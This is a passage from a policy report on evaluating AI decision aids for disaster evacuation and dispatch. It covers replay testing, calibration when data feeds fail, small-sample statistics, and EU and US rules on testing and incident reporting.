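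It is safer to use disasters that happened after the model's training data end, with web search switched off. Testers can also edit the record so that the wind turns and the fire stays in the mountains. A model that relies on the incoming data should then lower its probability that the town will burn, while one that relies on memory may still predict that it will.

Developers can also tune software to the test, as Google could when it reran a revised algorithm on the Turkish earthquake. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, advises them to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data. An agency could keep some of its replays secret, though this offers little protection if the disaster is famous. The people who answer the deferrals should not have worked on the original incident, because they would know how it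 ended.

### Calibration at each level of degradation

A single calibration figure can hide the most important failure. In an invented example, a decision aid gives a 4% chance of fire reaching a town in 2,000 replayed decisions.

| Feeds | Decisions | Fires expected at 4% | Fires that came | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 1,600 | 64 | 40 | 2.5% |
| One lost | 300 | 12 | 18 | 6% |
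| Most lost | 100 | 4 | 22 | 22% |
| All decisions | 2,000 | 80 | 80 | 4% |

When most feeds are lost, the aid is 96% confident that the fire won't come but is right only 78% of the time. Its overall calibration is still perfect because it is slightly underconfident when its data are good, and good data are common enough for this to cancel out the error.

With the evacuation threshold at 5%, the aid holds in all 2,000 cases. In the bottom group, holding leads to an average loss of 0.22 × 20 = 4.4 units, compared with 1 for an order. One repair is to replace the 4% with 22% whenever most feeds are down. Because the 22% comes from only 100 decisions, the true rate could be between about 15% and 31%, but an order would be worthwhile across that range.

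Counting lost feeds is only a rough way to group the results, because some feeds matter far more than others. A tester should also report results separately for each crucial feed.

### Scoring the person and the system together

The agency also needs the numbers of misses and false alarms at the threshold it will use. An aid that does poorly at 5% can still get a good score if the score averages over many thresholds. The agency must also know what share of cases the aid defers and what happens to those cases.

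In this invented example, the hazard came in 50 of 1,000 replayed decisions. The fallback rule was to do nothing if nobody answered.

| | All feeds working | Half the feeds lost |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions deferred | 100 | 400 |
| Misses among the aid's own decisions | 4 of 30 hazards | 1 of 14 hazards |
| Misses because a person judged wrongly | 2 | 4 |
| Misses because nobody answered in time | 0 | 14 |
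| Total misses | 6 of 50 hazards | 19 of 50 hazards |
| Total false alarms | 60 | 110 |

When feeds fail, the aid's own miss rate falls from 13% to 7% because it hands most of the hard cases to staff. But the combined miss rate for the aid and staff rises from 12% to 38%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise that the aid misses a smaller share of cases when feeds fail, even though residents would be worse off overall.

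The same replay can help the agency choose the fallback rule. Suppose that 150 of the 400 deferred decisions went unanswered, including the 14 missed hazards. If a miss carries 20 penalty points and an order carries 1, the 19 misses and 141 orders total 521 points. If the fallback had been to order an evacuation, there would have been 5 misses and 291 orders, for a total of 391. This rule scores better but produces 136 more false alarms, so the agency should decide whether residents will tolerate them before the rule takes effect.

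### Why a clean record proves so little

Suppose an aid has faced n disasters and missed none. If its true miss rate is p and the disasters are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Disasters with no misses | The true miss rate could still be |
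|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Showing that a miss rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 disasters without a miss. One miss in 300 raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6%. An agency would need about 1,200 disasters to show a rate below 1% separately for each of four levels of degradation.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred decisions from one fire don't count as 300 trials, because one mistaken belief about the wind could make all of them wrong. Replaying one fire 300 times with different feeds removed doesn't give 300 independent trials either. The replays are still useful for finding faults, since one failure is enough to show that something needs fixing.

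Even systems in daily use have short records. ShakeAlert has sent one wholly false alert and more than 170 real ones. On that evidence alone, the long-run share of false alerts could be nearly 3%.

It would be unreasonable to make an agency wait for 300 disasters, because people already make these decisions without measuring their error rates. An agency can accept a wide margin of doubt if the aid does clearly better than current practice on the same replays. But it should publish the number of disasters behind any claimed miss rate, so that nobody mistakes 12 successes for proof of a low miss rate.

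### Simulation, exercises and silent operation

Simulation can test the aid on disasters that haven't happened. A fire-spread model can produce thousands of fires, each with different wind and a different set of broken cameras. But if the model can't show fire moving from house to house, none of those fires will test whether the aid handles it. Simulating more fires with the same model doesn't help, because they all share this error.

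The most convincing simulations change one thing in real data. The 2025 flood experiments, for example, removed weather feeds from real river records. A tester should also remove feeds during the worst storms in the data, when outages are most likely.

Exercises can also test the people. In the 2026 virtual-reality study of fire commanders, a new display made a moderately complex incident less demanding but a mayday call more demanding. An exercise with only the moderate incident would have led to the wrong conclusion, so agencies should include the worst moment they can plausibly stage, with feeds failing and other decisions waiting.

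Live exercises can go wrong. Graff recounts that in 2023 the MyShake earthquake app woke users with a test alert at 3:19 a.m., seven hours early, and that a spokesman blamed a time-zone mix-up. The mistake was embarrassing but useful to discover, because the same kind of error could make old data look new in a real emergency.

In silent operation, the aid runs on live feeds while the staff work without seeing its output. Afterwards, the agency compares the aid's decisions with the staff's. This avoids hindsight because nobody knows the outcome while the aid is running. It also records how feeds fail, which gives testers better material than invented outages.

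In the Swedish ambulance trial, the model alone would have been right about 10 percentage points more often than dispatchers working without its advice, so a silent test, in which staff can't see the output, would have suggested a gain of that size. When dispatchers saw the advice, they improved by only about 6 points because they didn't always follow it. A silent test measures only the software's performance, so a trial in which staff can see the output has to follow.

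This check is also slow for rare hazards. If a dangerous fire threatens a county on 2% of days, the county has about 7 such days a year and more than 350 quiet ones. The quiet days are enough for a fair estimate of false alarms, but collecting 300 dangerous days would take 41 years. Fifty counties could collect that many in under a year by pooling their records, although one windstorm may threaten ten of them at once and should not count as ten independent tests.

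An agency also needs to decide what happens if the silent aid detects a fire that the staff have missed. Withholding the alert to protect the experiment would be indefensible. The agency could show a named supervisor only the most urgent alerts and mark those cases in the results.

Few researchers have tested any of this under realistic conditions. In *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, Shams reviewed 27 articles and reports and found mostly concepts, simulations and small demonstrations. Few addressed simultaneous disasters or damaged communications, the conditions in which an agency most needs to know how an AI system behaves.

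### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes the strictest testing duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch first responders, set their priorities or triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) give examples of where the boundary of this category lies.

| Use | Draft classification |
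|---|---|
| Sorting emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Recommending where to send wildfire crews | High-risk |
| Transcribing emergency calls and picking out keywords | Outside the category |
| Modelling wildfire spread or monitoring earthquakes, with no link to dispatch | Outside the category |
| Interpreting weather data to help place crews in advance, if analysts and a commander confirm the plan | Exempt |
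| Combining drone and sensor data to show where casualties are, without ranking them | Exempt |

On this reading, most earthquake alerts, flood forecasts and damage maps would be exempt from the duties. So would software that transcribes calls, although a transcription error made a routine police message in Missouri read as a report of a school shooting. The Commission correctly reasons that transcription doesn't evaluate the call, but the person or program that does evaluate it may have only the transcript.

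The case for exempting tools whose output people confirm is also weaker than it looks, because confirmation protects the public only if those people can tell good advice from bad. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers followed about 80% of the model's choices whether its confidence was high or low.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires providers to test high-risk systems before they go into service, against measures and probability thresholds chosen beforehand. Providers may also test in real-world conditions. The article does not mention lost feeds, but it requires providers to analyse "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and a network failure during a flood would be hard to call unforeseeable. A provider that tested a dispatch system only on clean data would be taking a legal risk as well as a practical one.

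The European Union's Digital Omnibus, signed in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city could therefore install a dispatch system in 2027 and run it unchanged for more than two years before the testing rules applied to it.

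### What American rules require

The main US federal rule comes from the OMB memorandum of April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A system stays in this category even with a person in the loop, whereas the European rules exempt preparatory tools.

Federal agencies had a year, until 3 April 2026, to apply a set of minimum practices to such systems or stop using them. FedScoop's *OMB’s AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists these practices, which include testing before deployment, continued monitoring, staff training and fail-safes that minimise harm. FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline. Some had complied, others had reclassified their systems or still had work to do, and a few appeared to have missed it.

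The memorandum allows exceptions. An agency can try out a system in a small, short pilot before completing every check if its chief AI officer approves. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, so outsiders can at least see which tests it skipped.

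These rules bind federal agencies, but sheriffs, fire departments and county emergency offices make most evacuation decisions. State rules are patchy. Jensen and colleagues report in their RAND survey that about 42% of states have an official policy on government use of AI, and about 41% had adopted AI-specific purchasing terms by 2025. Neither figure shows how many states require a test. The same tool may face a long review in one county and almost none in another, especially if staff sign up for a free version or pay with a purchasing card.

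### A clearinghouse for test results

Few county emergency offices could run the replays described here. Jensen and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the products they surveyed came with a claim to meet either of two leading AI governance standards. Even with such a claim, a buyer would not know how the product behaves when a feed fails.

Jensen and colleagues propose a national clearinghouse modelled on the magazine *Consumer Reports*, which tests household products for buyers. It would publish independent evaluations, buyers' guides and model contract language, and run pilots suited to offices with few staff. The US Department of Homeland Security already does something similar for responders' equipment through its SAVER programme. The National Research Council recommended such "honest broker" clearinghouses for disaster technology in 2007, but Jensen and colleagues found no prominent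 one for AI products.

Replay tests suit a clearinghouse because most of the work is in reconstructing the disaster. Once the clearinghouse has assembled the data from one flood, including when each piece arrived, it can test fifty products on it with the same feeds removed. Buyers could then compare the results, which they can't do when each vendor chooses its own test.

Jensen and colleagues suggest that technology companies and philanthropic organisations fund the clearinghouse together, which could compromise its independence. Companies that pay for it should have no say in which disasters it uses or whether it publishes a bad result. Evaluations will go out of date as vendors update their software, so each should name the version tested.

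A clearinghouse can test only the product, not the office that uses it. Each county has to find out for itself how fast its staff answer deferred questions at 3 a.m. Its state may not help much, since only 3% of state emergency offices make AI resources available to local or tribal ones.

### Who explains a failure, and when

Testing before a disaster works better when agencies learn from earlier failures, but organizations have been uneven in disclosing them. USGS published a station-by-station account of the false Nevada alert within 40 days. Google took 29 months to publish figures on its weak alerts in Turkey. Los Angeles County hired consultants to review the Eaton Fire alerts, and the first review took eight months. CrimeRadar apologised for the false school shooting alert and described its repairs only in general terms.

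Public pressure explains part of the difference. Graff reports that Governor Gavin Newsom linked the Nevada alert to federal staffing cuts. The Interior Department replied that the cause was "purely technical" and that politicising it was "deeply irresponsible". Arguments like this can make an agency defensive, but an agency faces no pressure to explain a failure that nobody notices.

Mandatory reports are meant to fill that gap. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), their aims include warning regulators early of harmful patterns and holding providers accountable. Early warning is especially important for rare faults. If a fault appears once in 300 incidents and a county uses the software in 10 incidents a year, the county will see it about once in 30 years. If a hundred such counties reported to one place, the fault would appear in their combined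 reports about three times a year.

*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Some incidents, including widespread infringements of people's rights, must be reported within two days. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

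The article took effect in August 2026, but it probably won't cover dispatch systems until the rules classifying them as high-risk apply in December 2027. It also requires reports to go to regulators but not to be made public, so a county choosing software might never see them. A false alarm that injured nobody would probably not count as a serious incident, although it could reveal the fault that later causes a miss.

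The strongest argument against mandatory reporting is the burden on small offices. Jensen and colleagues describe funding and staffing as the most persistent obstacles to adopting AI, and note that compliance work takes time from staff who have little to spare. A two-person office can't write an engineering report in the week after a flood. To avoid the paperwork, it might also stop using a helpful tool or stop looking closely for errors.

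Putting the duty on the provider, as the EU does, answers much of this objection. The software can save its inputs, probabilities and deferrals automatically, and the county only has to send a short notice that something went wrong. The provider has the engineers to do the rest, though it also has an incentive to conclude that its software was not at fault.

If a decision aid passes an evacuation question to a commander who never sees it, the provider can report that the software worked as designed, and the county can reply that it received no usable warning. A reporting rule for decision aids should therefore cover any serious harm that follows an unanswered deferral, whoever was at fault. It should require the provider to include the message, the time it was sent and the deadline it gave.
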